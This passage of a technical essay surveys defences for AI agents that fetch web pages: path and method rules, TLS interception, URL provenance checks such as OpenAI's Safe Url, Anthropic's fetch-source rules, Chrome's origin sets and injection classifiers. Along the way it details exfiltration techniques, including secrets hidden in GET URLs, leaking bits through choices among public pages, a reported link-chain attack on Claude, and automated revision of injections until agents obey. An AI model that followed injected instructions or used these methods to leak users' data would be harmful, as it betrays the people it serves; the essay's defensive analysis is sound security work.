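If a harmful page has its own URL, an operator can block it without blocking the rest of the host. The rule has to match the path, and sometimes the request method too, since reading a page and posting to it may differ only in the method. TLS hides both from the network, so the check has to run before encryption or at a proxy that can decrypt the request.

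### Checking before encryption

A fetching tool has the full URL before it sends anything, so it can apply a path rule without decrypting any traffic. For example, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, says the tool's list of allowed domains supports subpaths. But an agent that can run commands could still fetch a blocked page with curl.

Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a way to control network access for all the code that an agent writes for Cloudflare's own runtime. The code's calls to `fetch()` and `connect()` both go to a gateway function written by the operator. The gateway can inspect each `fetch()` request, then change, block or forward it. `connect()` opens a raw connection, which could carry traffic the code has already encrypted, so an operator who relies on path rules should refuse it.

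This works for small programs written for that runtime. A coding agent that uses Git, compilers and package managers needs an ordinary machine, where each program does its own encryption.

### TLS interception step by step

On an ordinary machine, the operator can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex's local proxy has to decrypt traffic to enforce the mode that allows only read-only request methods.

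GitHub's *SSL Bump* documents this technique for GitHub's Agentic Workflow Firewall, which runs an agent's commands in a container and filters their traffic. By default, the firewall checks only domains. With interception turned on, a request to GitHub goes through these steps:

1. At the start of the session, the firewall creates a certificate authority (CA), which can issue certificates for any site. It adds the CA to those that programs in the agent's container trust.
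2. A program in the container asks the proxy for a connection to `github.com`.
3. The proxy answers in GitHub's place with a certificate from the new CA. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and compares its full URL with the allowed patterns.
5. If the URL matches, the proxy opens a new encrypted connection to the real `github.com` and forwards the request.

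The proxy now has access to the passwords, cookies and access tokens in the agent's traffic. Its logs contain full URLs, which may include temporary sign-in codes. It also has to verify the real site's certificate, because the agent's program receives only the proxy's own.

Anyone who steals the CA's private key can impersonate any HTTPS site to the programs that trust the CA. GitHub limits this risk by creating a new CA for each session, making it expire within a day, and installing it only in the container. But the firewall stores the key in a temporary directory on the host machine, where an attacker who escapes the container could read it. An abrupt shutdown may also prevent the firewall from deleting the key.

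GitHub therefore says that interception is not appropriate for "Running untrusted code or AI agents". But the firewall is designed for AI agents, and GitHub's *Network Permissions* still offers interception as an option in agentic workflows. An operator who uses interception should at least keep the proxy and its key on a machine the agent can't reach by escaping its container.

Cloudflare also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, but its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) says the private key never leaves a helper process in the container runtime. This avoids leaving the key in a temporary file, although a flaw in the helper process could still expose it.

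Interception also breaks some programs. A program with certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates for a site, so it rejects the proxy's. Other programs have their own list of trusted CAs, so the operator has to add the proxy's CA there too. GitHub's firewall can't inspect HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol.

When a program doesn't work under interception, the usual remedy is to exempt its domain from interception. Voinov's *Filtering Wire Messenger* exempts all of `wire.com` for a chat program with this problem. The proxy can apply only a domain rule to an exempted domain, so an operator should exempt a domain only if such a rule would be acceptable for it.

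### Writing a path rule

In GitHub's Agentic Workflow Firewall, the entry `https://github.com/myorg/*` is meant to allow one organisation's repositories and block everyone else's. An entry must begin with `https://` and include a path, and the firewall rejects very broad patterns such as `https://*`.

The firewall for the Copilot coding agent uses a simpler form of rule. An entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` covers that address and everything below it, including `/project-1/tags/latest`, but GitHub says it doesn't cover `/project-2` on the same host.

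Wildcards in paths can be as confusing as wildcards in domains. GitHub says an asterisk matches characters within one segment of a path, so it stops at a slash. But one of its examples is `https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues`, and real addresses of this kind have two segments where the asterisk is, the owner and the repository. If the asterisk stops at a slash, the example matches no repository's issues.

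A similar problem may affect a deny rule in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, which documents the rules for the OpenShell agent sandbox. The rule is meant to stop an agent from submitting code reviews on GitHub, but its pattern, `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews`, also has one asterisk where the address has both an owner and a repository. OpenShell has a separate double asterisk for longer matches, which suggests that the single one stops at a slash, so the rule would not match these requests. An operator would soon notice this mistake in an allow rule, because the agent's requests would fail. A deny rule that matches nothing lets requests through silently, so the operator should test it with a request it ought to block.

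Cloudflare lets the operator write the rule as code. Its *Handle outbound traffic* describes functions that receive outbound requests, including the URL and method, and forward or block them. Such a function could allow an agent to read one directory and post to another, or apply a different rule for each user. But in Cloudflare's Containers product, these functions don't receive HTTPS requests unless the operator turns on interception, and they never receive traffic on ports other than 80 and 443. To close those other ports, the operator has to turn off general internet access.

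### Testing a rule for one repository

Suppose a team wants its agent to reach only the repository at `code.example/ours/manual`, on a service where strangers also have accounts. A careful rule first normalises the path, converting equivalent spellings to one standard form. It then allows only `/ours/manual` itself and paths beginning with `/ours/manual/`. A rule that allowed any path beginning with `/ours/manual` would also allow other repositories, such as `/ours/manual-old`.

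| Requested path | Careless rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| `/ours/manual/setup` | allows it | allows it |
| `/ours/manual-old/setup` | allows it wrongly | blocks it |
| `/ours/manual/../../stranger/tool` | allows it wrongly | blocks it |
| `/ours/%6Danual/setup` | blocks it wrongly | allows it |
| `/ours//manual/setup` | blocks it wrongly | allows it |
| `/ours/manual.git/info/refs` | allows it | blocks it wrongly |

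The path with `/../` leads to a stranger's repository, because each `..` removes the segment before it. Many programs resolve such a path before sending it, but an agent that writes its own code can send it unchanged. `%6D` is another way to write the letter m. The table is for a server that treats a double slash as a single one. Git might use the last address to download the repository, so the team has to add `/ours/manual.git/` to the better rule.

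Normalising the path helps only if the server interprets it the same way as the proxy. The operator can choose how the proxy interprets a host name, but the meaning of a path depends on the server. For instance, one server may treat `%2F` as a slash between two directories, while another treats it as part of a name. OpenShell rejects `%2F` in paths by default, but operators can permit it for services that need it, such as the npm package registry. Rejecting ambiguous spellings is safer than guessing how the server will interpret them, and it rarely blocks ordinary pages.

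The repository's files may also be spread over several hosts. A request for a release file could redirect to `files.example`, where the path contains a long identifier that doesn't show which repository the file belongs to. A tool that checks each redirect would block the download, and the team couldn't write an equivalent path rule for `files.example`.

GitHub has a milder form of this problem. It serves raw files from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, and programs use `api.github.com` to work with repositories. GitHub's guide to agentic workflows says that an entry for `github.com` covers `raw.githubusercontent.com`, although that host isn't a subdomain of `github.com`. OpenAI and Docker list `githubusercontent.com` separately. The operator should test each host and write a path rule for each one the agent needs.

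A browser agent also has to load scripts, styles and images, often from a shared directory such as `/assets/` or from another host. If the path rule blocks them, the page may appear broken or blank. A tool that reads only the page's HTML doesn't need these files, but it may miss text that a script would have loaded.

Some sites load nearly everything through one address. With GraphQL, a common language for requesting data, a program might send every request to `/graphql` and specify the data in the body. OpenShell can read the body and allow only certain operations, such as queries for the field `repository`. But its rules match the operation and its top-level fields, not the values that specify which repository to query, so the team would also need to limit the account's permissions.

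Writing and maintaining all these entries takes work, and an agent can do some of it. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the agent reads why its requests were blocked and drafts a policy that allows write access to one GitHub repository. The user reviews the draft before applying it. An agent under an attacker's influence could draft a policy that is too broad, so the user has to review it carefully.

### How Google Safe Browsing matches a URL

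Entries in a single list can differ in how much of a site they cover. Google Safe Browsing is a service that web browsers use to warn people about phishing and malware. Google's *SafeBrowsing Design*, an early description of the service, gives examples of entries that cover a whole host, one directory, or one page with a particular query.

Google's *URLs and Hashing* describes the current matching procedure. The browser or other client first normalises the URL, which includes decoding percent-escapes until none are left, converting the host to lower case, resolving `/../`, and merging repeated slashes. It ignores the scheme and port.

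The client then combines up to five versions of the host with up to six versions of the path, for at most 30 combinations. The host versions range from the registrable domain to the full host. The path versions are the full path with its query, the path without the query, and up to four directories starting from the root.

For the invented address `https://pages.sitehost.example/ours/manual/setup.html?lang=en`, there are two versions of the host and five of the path, so the client checks ten combinations:

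| With the full host | With the registrable domain | What an entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| `pages.sitehost.example/ours/manual/setup.html?lang=en` | `sitehost.example/ours/manual/setup.html?lang=en` | the page with this query |
| `pages.sitehost.example/ours/manual/setup.html` | `sitehost.example/ours/manual/setup.html` | the page with any query |
| `pages.sitehost.example/ours/manual/` | `sitehost.example/ours/manual/` | everything in the manual's directory |
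| `pages.sitehost.example/ours/` | `sitehost.example/ours/` | everything in the tenant's directory |
| `pages.sitehost.example/` | `sitehost.example/` | the whole host or domain |

A match on any combination flags the URL. Google could therefore list `pages.sitehost.example/stranger/` without affecting the operator's manual. The client uses the Public Suffix List to find the registrable domain. If `sitehost.example` were on that list, the client wouldn't check the right-hand column, so one entry couldn't flag every tenant that has its own subdomain.

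The four directories include the root, so a directory entry can be at most three levels below it. To cover a deeper directory, Google would have to list its pages individually or flag a larger directory that contains it.

To avoid revealing the addresses it checks, the client applies the hash function SHA-256 to each combination, which produces a 32-byte value that can't be directly turned back into the original text. When the client queries Google, it sends only the first 4 bytes of a hash. Google returns any full hashes on its list that begin with those bytes, and the client looks for an exact match itself.

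Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values. If there were 430 billion combinations on the web (an invented figure), about 100 of them would share each value, so Google couldn't tell from one value which address the client had checked. The client can reveal even less by downloading lists of shortened hashes and sending Google only the shortened hashes that appear on those lists.

Google can still identify some hashed addresses by hashing addresses it already has and looking for the same first 4 bytes. If it correctly guesses the host from one value, it can often identify the page from another. Even on a site with a million pages, the chance that some other page shares a given page's value is only about 1 in 4,300. A private address that Google has never seen is much harder to identify.

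Hashing also requires addresses to be normalised consistently, because two spellings of the same address have unrelated hashes. Google Cloud's *Hashing URLs* says that the client's steps for Web Risk, a similar service for businesses, mirror those the server uses to maintain its lists.

An agent's operator could use the same matching procedure with its own blocklist of pages known to contain hostile instructions.

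### Limiting the agent to reading methods

Codex's cloud version has an option that limits requests to the reading methods GET, HEAD (which fetches only a page's headers) and OPTIONS (which is used to find out what the server supports). OpenShell's "read-only" setting permits the same three, while an example from Cloudflare permits only GET.

This limit blocks ordinary uploads, which use POST or PUT. It would stop the malicious script in OpenAI's GitHub example, which uses POST, but the script could send the same data in the URL of a GET request.

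Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this a common way to steal data. Anthropic also warns that website publishers may keep any values its fetching tool sends in a URL.

The method limit slows down large leaks. A 2,000-character URL can carry about 1,500 bytes of encoded data, so leaking a one-megabyte file would take about 670 requests. Somebody might notice so many requests to an unfamiliar server, but an access key is short enough to leak in a single request.

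A request that uses a reading method, such as GET, can also change something on the server, because each site's developers decide what its addresses do. Opening a link in an email may unsubscribe the user or confirm an order, and on a badly designed site it might delete a record. A proxy can't detect these effects from the method.

A WebSocket connection begins with a GET request and then stays open for messages in both directions, so a method check that examines only the first request would miss any data the agent sends afterwards. OpenShell's read-only setting permits the initial request but not the client's text messages.

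Rules on the request method can also block harmless reads, because some of them use POST. NVIDIA's example rules for Git include POST requests to an address ending in `git-upload-pack`, which are used to download a repository despite the name. Git's manual lists `upload-pack` as the server command for fetching and `receive-pack` as the one for pushing changes. If an operator allows only reading methods, the agent may therefore be able to view a repository in a browser but not download it with Git.

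Method limits work better when the operator also limits the destination. The next table compares these limits for the team's repository on `code.example`, assuming that the path rule also covers the address Git uses.

| What the agent tries to do | Reading methods only, on any site | Any method, only in the repository | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the manual | allowed | allowed | allowed |
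| Upload a key to a stranger's server | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Put a key in a URL on a stranger's server | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Post a key as a public comment on the manual | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Download the repository with Git | blocked | allowed | blocked |

With both limits, all three attempts to leak the key fail. The team can make Git work again by allowing POST to the one address Git uses for downloads. The agent could still put a key in a URL within the repository, but only the hosting company would receive it.

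This protection weakens if the agent has to post comments. A request that posts a comment containing a key can have the same path and method as one that posts a useful comment, so only a check on the text could tell them apart. For a research agent, which can't be limited to a short list of sites, Willison argues that the best protection against these leaks is to stop it from fetching URLs it has made up itself.

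## Checking whether the exact URL is already public

A URL provenance check tests where an exact URL came from, so that an agent's tools can tell URLs that already existed from ones the agent made up, and refuse to fetch the made-up ones. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such a check for ChatGPT and related agents.

### How OpenAI's check works

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records the URLs it finds on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, software looks for that URL in the crawler's record. The agent loads the page if the URL is there; otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. After a warning, the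 user can still open the link. The check also applies to images, which a product may load without the user noticing.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. First, a link to a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one. Second, people visit far more sites than a strict list is likely to cover, so they see frequent warnings and learn to click through them without thinking.

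The second argument also applies to OpenAI's own check, which warns about harmless pages that the crawler hasn't recorded. The number of warnings depends on how many of the pages that agents open are in the record, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that figure. Telling the agent to try another site spares the user a warning, but the agent may then answer from a worse source.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. It covers navigations and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and navigations in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question across many sources. OpenAI says its safety training makes the model refuse most attacks of this kind. Safe Url is meant for the cases where the model doesn't refuse. In 2025, outside researchers reported one attack, an email disguised as routine personnel work, that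 succeeded in 50% of tests.

### Why a match is reassuring

The argument for fetching a recorded URL has four steps:

1. The crawler recorded the URL without access to the user's conversation or private data.
2. The private data therefore had no influence on the text of the URL.
3. The agent requests exactly that URL and sends nothing else that could contain private data.
4. The text of the request therefore reveals none of the conversation's secrets.

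The first step would fail if the crawler's record included URLs that agents had requested. An agent could then request a URL containing a secret, and the software would treat that URL as public from then on. A private URL can also become public by accident, for example if someone posts a link that contains their email address. OpenAI claims only that a public URL is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data.

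The third step depends on how strictly the software compares URLs. If it ignored the query, an agent could put private data in it and still get a match. If it ignored smaller differences, such as two spellings of the same path, the choice of spelling could carry information. The tool should therefore request the recorded spelling instead of the model's. It should also run the check before the DNS lookup, because a host name can contain private data and the lookup may send it to a server that the attacker controls. The argument covers only ordinary fetches, because a match doesn't make the body of a POST request safe.

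The check handles open redirects better than a domain rule that applies only to the first address. In the earlier example, the link to `portal.example/leave` contained a customer's name, so a crawler without access to that name would be very unlikely to have recorded the link. The software would refuse it before the portal received anything.

A recorded URL can still redirect to an unrecorded one. If the agent sent no cookies, the server has no private data from the conversation to put in the new address. If the agent is signed in, the server might add an account name or a temporary sign-in code. Repeating the check at every redirect is safer but would block many sign-ins and downloads. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how Safe Url treats redirects from a recorded URL.

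### Three addresses on one news site

Suppose a user named Ana Ruiz asks an agent about a harbour, and the agent could open any of three addresses on a news site. The first leads to a public article. The second contains Ana's name, which the agent added because of hidden instructions. The third leads to a harmless page that the newspaper published ten minutes ago.

| Address | In the crawler's record? | URL provenance check | Domain rule that allows `news.example` |
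|---|---|---|---|
| `news.example/harbour-reopens` | yes | fetches it | allows it |
| `news.example/harbour-reopens?reader=ana-ruiz` | no | refuses or warns | allows it wrongly |
| `news.example/ferry-timetable` | no | refuses or warns needlessly | allows it |

The check stops the leak but also blocks a harmless address, because it treats the second and third addresses the same way. Crawlers miss many other harmless addresses, including pages behind a sign-in, private links to shared documents, and results pages that a site creates for each search. An agent that works mainly on a company's internal systems would find almost no matches, so an allowlist would suit it better. A research agent gains more from the check, since it isn't confined to a list of sites.

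Some unrecorded URLs contain private data for a good reason. For example, an agent looking up a train may need to include the user's home town and travel date. The check can't distinguish this from theft, but the user often can. When Safe Url asks for confirmation, it shows the user the information the agent would send, which is more useful than a general warning about an unfamiliar site.

### How much the choice of page can reveal

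Even if every URL is public, the agent's choice among them can depend on private information. Suppose an attacker has N pages in the crawler's record and can read the server logs for all of them. The attacker learns from each fetch which page the agent chose, which is at most log₂ N bits of information. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. With 1,024 pages, the limit is 10 bits per fetch, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over k fetches, the limit is k × log₂ N bits.

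By comparison, a 2,000-character URL that the model writes itself can hold about 12,000 bits. In this example, the check therefore cuts the maximum leak per fetch by a factor of about 1,200.

| Private information | Size in bits | Fewest fetches with URLs the model writes | Fewest fetches with 1,024 recorded pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random four-digit code | 13.3 | 1 | 2 |
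| A random 128-bit key | 128 | 1 | 13 |
| A one-megabyte file | 8 million | about 670 | 800,000 |

The check makes it impractical to steal a large file, but it protects short secrets much less, since a single fetch could reveal whether the user has a particular illness. Adding pages helps the attacker only slowly. A million recorded pages would raise the limit from 10 bits to about 20, so the key would take at least 7 fetches instead of 13. These numbers assume the model makes the intended choice every time, so a real attack would probably need more fetches. They also leave out the timing of requests and the possibility of making no request, which could reveal a little more.

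The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this remaining leak in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he says that OpenAI's technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges it too. An attacker may not need to create new pages, because a large website or blog probably has enough pages in the record already.

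Rehberger suggests that the tool could make such attacks harder by caching each response for a few minutes, so that a repeated request would not reach the server. It could also block repeat visits to the same URL in one session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

Banning repeat visits works best against an attacker with few pages. With 32 pages and no ban, 26 fetches could convey a 128-bit key. With the ban, the agent can make at most 32 fetches, which convey no more than about 119 bits even if the attacker learns their exact order. With 1,024 pages, the ban makes almost no difference, because 13 fetches of different pages can still convey nearly 130 bits. Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order. If the attacker couldn't recover the order at all, those 13 fetches would convey at most about 97 bits.

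A limit on the total number of fetches helps no matter how many pages the attacker has. For example, five fetches from 1,024 pages can convey at most 50 bits. A domain allowlist can do better if the attacker can't read the logs of any permitted site, but it brings back the false blocks that the URL check was meant to reduce.

### Applying the check everywhere

Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check or use it, and his own reports give some reason for that worry. He told OpenAI about the URL leak in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first safeguard that December. He later found ways around it and found that the macOS and iOS apps had no such safeguard. Around August 2025, OpenAI added measures that stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. He calls the new design a significant improvement, though not a complete solution.

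Microsoft's response to the same problem in Bing Chat was simpler. According to Rehberger, it changed a security header in May 2023 to block images in general. A broad restriction is easier to apply consistently because software doesn't have to judge each image URL, but it means the product can't display images.

Tests of the finished product can't easily isolate what the URL check contributes. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether language models could be made to leak confidential values from their context. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model leaked in up to 100% of trials through the API, the interface for developers. The researchers couldn't inspect ChatGPT's internal workings, so they don't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible with a true leak rate of about 6%.

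The paper's results are a clearer reason to have some check outside the model. A confidentiality instruction that forbade revealing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. When the instruction named specific behaviours without that clause, the rate was 48.8%. A URL check still depends on its matching rules, but not on how the model interprets an instruction.

### How Chrome limits URLs the model writes

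Parker says that Google's Chrome similarly uses ordinary code to limit the URLs its agent's model generates to known, public ones, because a generated URL could otherwise leak private information. He doesn't say which record Chrome checks URLs against or what the agent does when a URL has no match.

Chrome's design adds a separate check, in which a second model judges whether a new origin is relevant to the user's task when the agent tries to open it. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. The relevance check may keep the agent away from an attacker's recorded pages on an unrelated site, which the public-URL check alone would not do. It offers less protection if the attacker's site is plausibly part of the task, such as a small shop selling the product the user wants.

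### Accepting only URLs from the conversation

Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers checks URLs against the conversation instead of a public record. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the tool can fetch a URL only if it has appeared in a user's message, a result from a tool that the developer runs, or the results of an earlier web search or fetch. It can't fetch a URL that appears only in Claude's own output or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

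The tool also refuses URLs longer than 250 characters. It rejects a URL that seems to contain a password or an API key, unless the same credential appears in the system prompt or the text of a user's message. This exception lets a user deliberately supply a private link, but it also means the filter doesn't protect a key the user has pasted into the chat. The main protection for that key is the rule against URLs that Claude has made up.

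A tool result can undermine that rule by repeating text Claude wrote. If Claude runs a command that prints a URL, the URL appears in the result, and the fetch tool accepts it by default. The developer can prevent this with the `url_sources` setting, which can exclude the command tool's results while still accepting URLs from other sources.

The conversation rule also relies on a weaker premise than OpenAI's check. A link on a page the agent has just read may be new, and may even have been created by an attacker for that visit. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a crawler to record the link, and can offer different links after seeing which one the agent followed.

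Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used this weakness against Claude's chat product. The product's fetch tool accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could show Claude a series of links and learn something from each one it chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. His site showed the hostile text only to Claude's fetch tool, which made the attack harder to spot. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

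The API documentation still lists earlier fetch results as an allowed source by default. A developer can use `url_sources` to accept links from search results but not from fetched pages. This blocks the method Paul used, but the agent then cannot follow a link from a manual's contents page to a chapter unless the user or another permitted source supplies the chapter's URL.

Anthropic warns that some risk of exfiltration remains when the tool handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. It suggests that developers turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict the permitted domains. The limit on fetches is off by default and currently applies to each turn of the conversation separately, so an attacker could collect more information over several turns.

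The next table compares Anthropic's default API rule with OpenAI's check. The entry for user-supplied links is based on Rehberger's understanding that ChatGPT treats a URL in a user's message as safe for that chat session.

| URL the agent wants to fetch | OpenAI's check | Anthropic's API tool by default |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded public article from a search result | fetches it | fetches it |
| A recorded public article that only the model has mentioned | fetches it | refuses |
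| A public address to which the model has added private data | refuses or warns | refuses |
| A new page whose URL the user supplied | fetches it | fetches it |
| A new link on a page the agent has just fetched | refuses or warns | fetches it |

The conversation rule doesn't need a crawler or a large index, and it works with new and private pages if the user supplies their URLs. OpenAI's check lets the agent use public URLs that nobody has mentioned, and it is stricter about URLs that a hostile page supplies. A developer could require a URL from a fetched page to pass both tests, while still accepting unrecorded URLs from the user. This would stop an attacker from creating new links during the session, though the agent's choice among recorded pages could still reveal some information.

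### Pages and actions that a URL check doesn't cover

The public-URL checks and the conversation rule both address exfiltration through a URL, but neither shows that a page is safe for the agent to read. A crawler can record a page that contains hostile instructions, and a user can paste a link to one. OpenAI says its check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

According to OpenAI's March post, such an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous once the attacker controls how the agent uses it. The URL check restricts one sink, the ability to fetch URLs. Posting an access token as a review comment, as in GitLab's example, uses another.

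An agent that can run commands may be able to bypass the tool that checks URLs, as it can with a path rule. Applying the URL check to those commands would again require TLS interception. Without interception, the operator has to use a domain rule for the commands or turn off their network access.

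## Checks on page content, page elements and actions

A shop's product page can pass a domain rule, a path rule and a URL check even though one of its reviews contains instructions for AI agents. To catch this, the agent's software has to look beyond the URL and check the page's content, its separate elements, or the action the agent proposes after reading the page.

Each check needs different information. A content check needs the page in the form the agent will receive, which may be HTML, plain text or a screenshot. An element check also needs the page's structure, which shows where the shop's description ends and the reviews begin. An action check needs to know what the action would do, and often what the user asked for. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) points out that a web action by itself gives little indication of what it will do. A tool called `send_email` has an obvious purpose,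 but `click(101)` could buy a kettle, reply to a stranger or open an advertisement, depending on the page.

Content and element checks run only after the page arrives, which is too late to stop a leak in the URL, so they can't replace a test of whether the URL is already public. An action check runs before the agent clicks or submits anything, so it can still prevent a leak through that action.

### How injection classifiers work

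A classifier for indirect prompt injection is a model that reads a page and scores how likely it is to contain instructions meant to divert an agent. The software flags pages that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages. The classifier can't just look for commands, because ordinary pages contain many too, such as "Add to basket" and "Enter your postcode".

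Chrome runs a classifier on every page its agent sees. According to Parker, the classifier runs at the same time as the model that plans the agent's next step, and blocks actions based on content it judges to be deliberately targeting that model. The planning model may therefore have already read the hostile text by the time the classifier blocks an action. Parker says the classifier can't flag everything that might influence the model. Google tests Chrome's defences with automatically generated hostile sites and pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches, but he gives no error rates.

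### Missed attacks and false alarms

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on web pages. The researchers built 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attacked page and a copy without the injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a page that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injected text and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 pairs and used the other 9,175 to compare it with general-purpose models that were only prompted to look for injections.

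The next table shows results for HTML pages. The missed-attack figures follow from each model's accuracy and false alarms, because the test had roughly equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | about 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | about 2% |
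| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | about 89% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed few attacks, but only because it also flagged two thirds of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 traded missed attacks against false alarms differently, and neither came close to BrowseSafe-Guard, a small trained detector, on both errors at once. However, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection, so its lead may be smaller on other pages. It was also less accurate when the same pages were in Markdown, a plain-text format, flagging 7.4% of clean pages and missing about 6% of attacks. An operator should test a detector on pages in the form the agent receives.

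Real attacks may be harder to detect than these. To find the injections, Chen and colleagues started with pages that an existing classifier or a set of 25 text patterns had flagged. They kept a page only if it received at least four of six votes from three language models, which voted twice each. The test therefore excluded any injection too subtle for these filters to catch.

Even a detector with a low rate of false alarms can become likely to raise one over a long task. If it wrongly flags a share f of clean pages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n clean pages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a task that opens 20 clean pages, this is about 24% at BrowseSafe-Guard's rate and 95% at GPT-6 Astra's. The real figures could differ, because every clean page in the test was a copy of a page that had contained an injection, and ordinary pages may be easier to classify.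 But hostile pages are so rare that most alarms would probably still be false.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on data an agent receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. He ran the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. Since nobody had tampered with the data, every alarm on these outputs was false. He then inserted known attacks and ran the calls again. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

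To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean inputs in a test, then counted the attacks each detector caught. The figures in the first two columns are based on the detectors' ordinary thresholds instead.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
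|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

An operator who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would find that it stops most harmless AgentDojo tasks at its ordinary threshold and lets nearly all AgentDojo attacks through at the stricter one. One of its false alarms was for a message that only confirmed a password change.

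The likely explanation is training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those texts appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than texts it had never seen (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs had trained on inputs that resembled an agent's. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs in a form they have trained on. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. An operator can therefore learn a good deal about a detector's false alarms by running it on the agent's own harmless traffic.

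Detection also depends on the form of the attack. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports that text detectors caught nearly all the explicit instructions from two attack methods. They caught only 0% to 8% of altered image captions and interface text without explicit instructions, and did equally badly on one set of fake pop-ups that had them. These low rates matter for attacks like the helpful-looking comments in *Mind the Web*.

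### Attackers who revise their text

All these tests used fixed attacks, so Liu calls his detection rates upper bounds. Chen and colleagues also built a system that revises an injection after each failure. It runs the target agent in a closed environment and checks whether the attack achieved its goal. If it didn't, one model analyzes why and another rewrites the injection. The system repeats this until the attack succeeds or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

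Injections that originally succeeded on only a few percent of tasks succeeded on up to 95.4% after revision, with an average of 78.8% across the agents tested. These figures measure how often agents obeyed the injections, not how often a detector would miss them, though an attacker could also revise text to evade a detector.

Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task. A separate detector is therefore more useful if ordinary software blocks the agent's actions after an alarm than if the detector only warns the agent.

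### Chrome's readable and writable origins

A content check applies one verdict to the whole page, so it has the same problem as a domain rule on a smaller scale. If it blocks a product page because of one review, the agent also loses the description and all the honest reviews. An element check can remove or restrict part of the page and leave the rest.

Chrome's design divides pages by origin (scheme, host and port) and keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. The model doesn't receive frames from any other origin. A gating function with no access to untrusted web content decides whether an origin that the planning model proposes is relevant to the task.

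Suppose a user asks the agent to compare a recipe with a shopping basket and order what is missing. The recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Hostile text in the recipe then could not make the agent post anything on the recipe site, and the agent could send data from either site only to the shop. It could not access the user's webmail, even if the user was signed in to it in the same browser.

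Google first shipped a simpler version. Parker says it tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google would tune the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. Without a separate read-only set, the browser couldn't let the agent read the recipe site without also letting it act there.

Neither version separates two users' text within one origin. If the shop includes its reviews in the product page, then the hostile review, the honest reviews and the description all have the same origin. If an outside company supplies the reviews in a frame, Chrome can hide the frame, but that hides every review.

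### How Prismata divides a page

Prismata, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, divides a page by who wrote each part. It recognises four kinds of author: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. It doesn't need the site's owner to mark these parts. Each time the agent is about to read a page, Prismata processes a captured copy:

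1. A language model reads the user's task, without the page, and decides which kinds of content the task needs.
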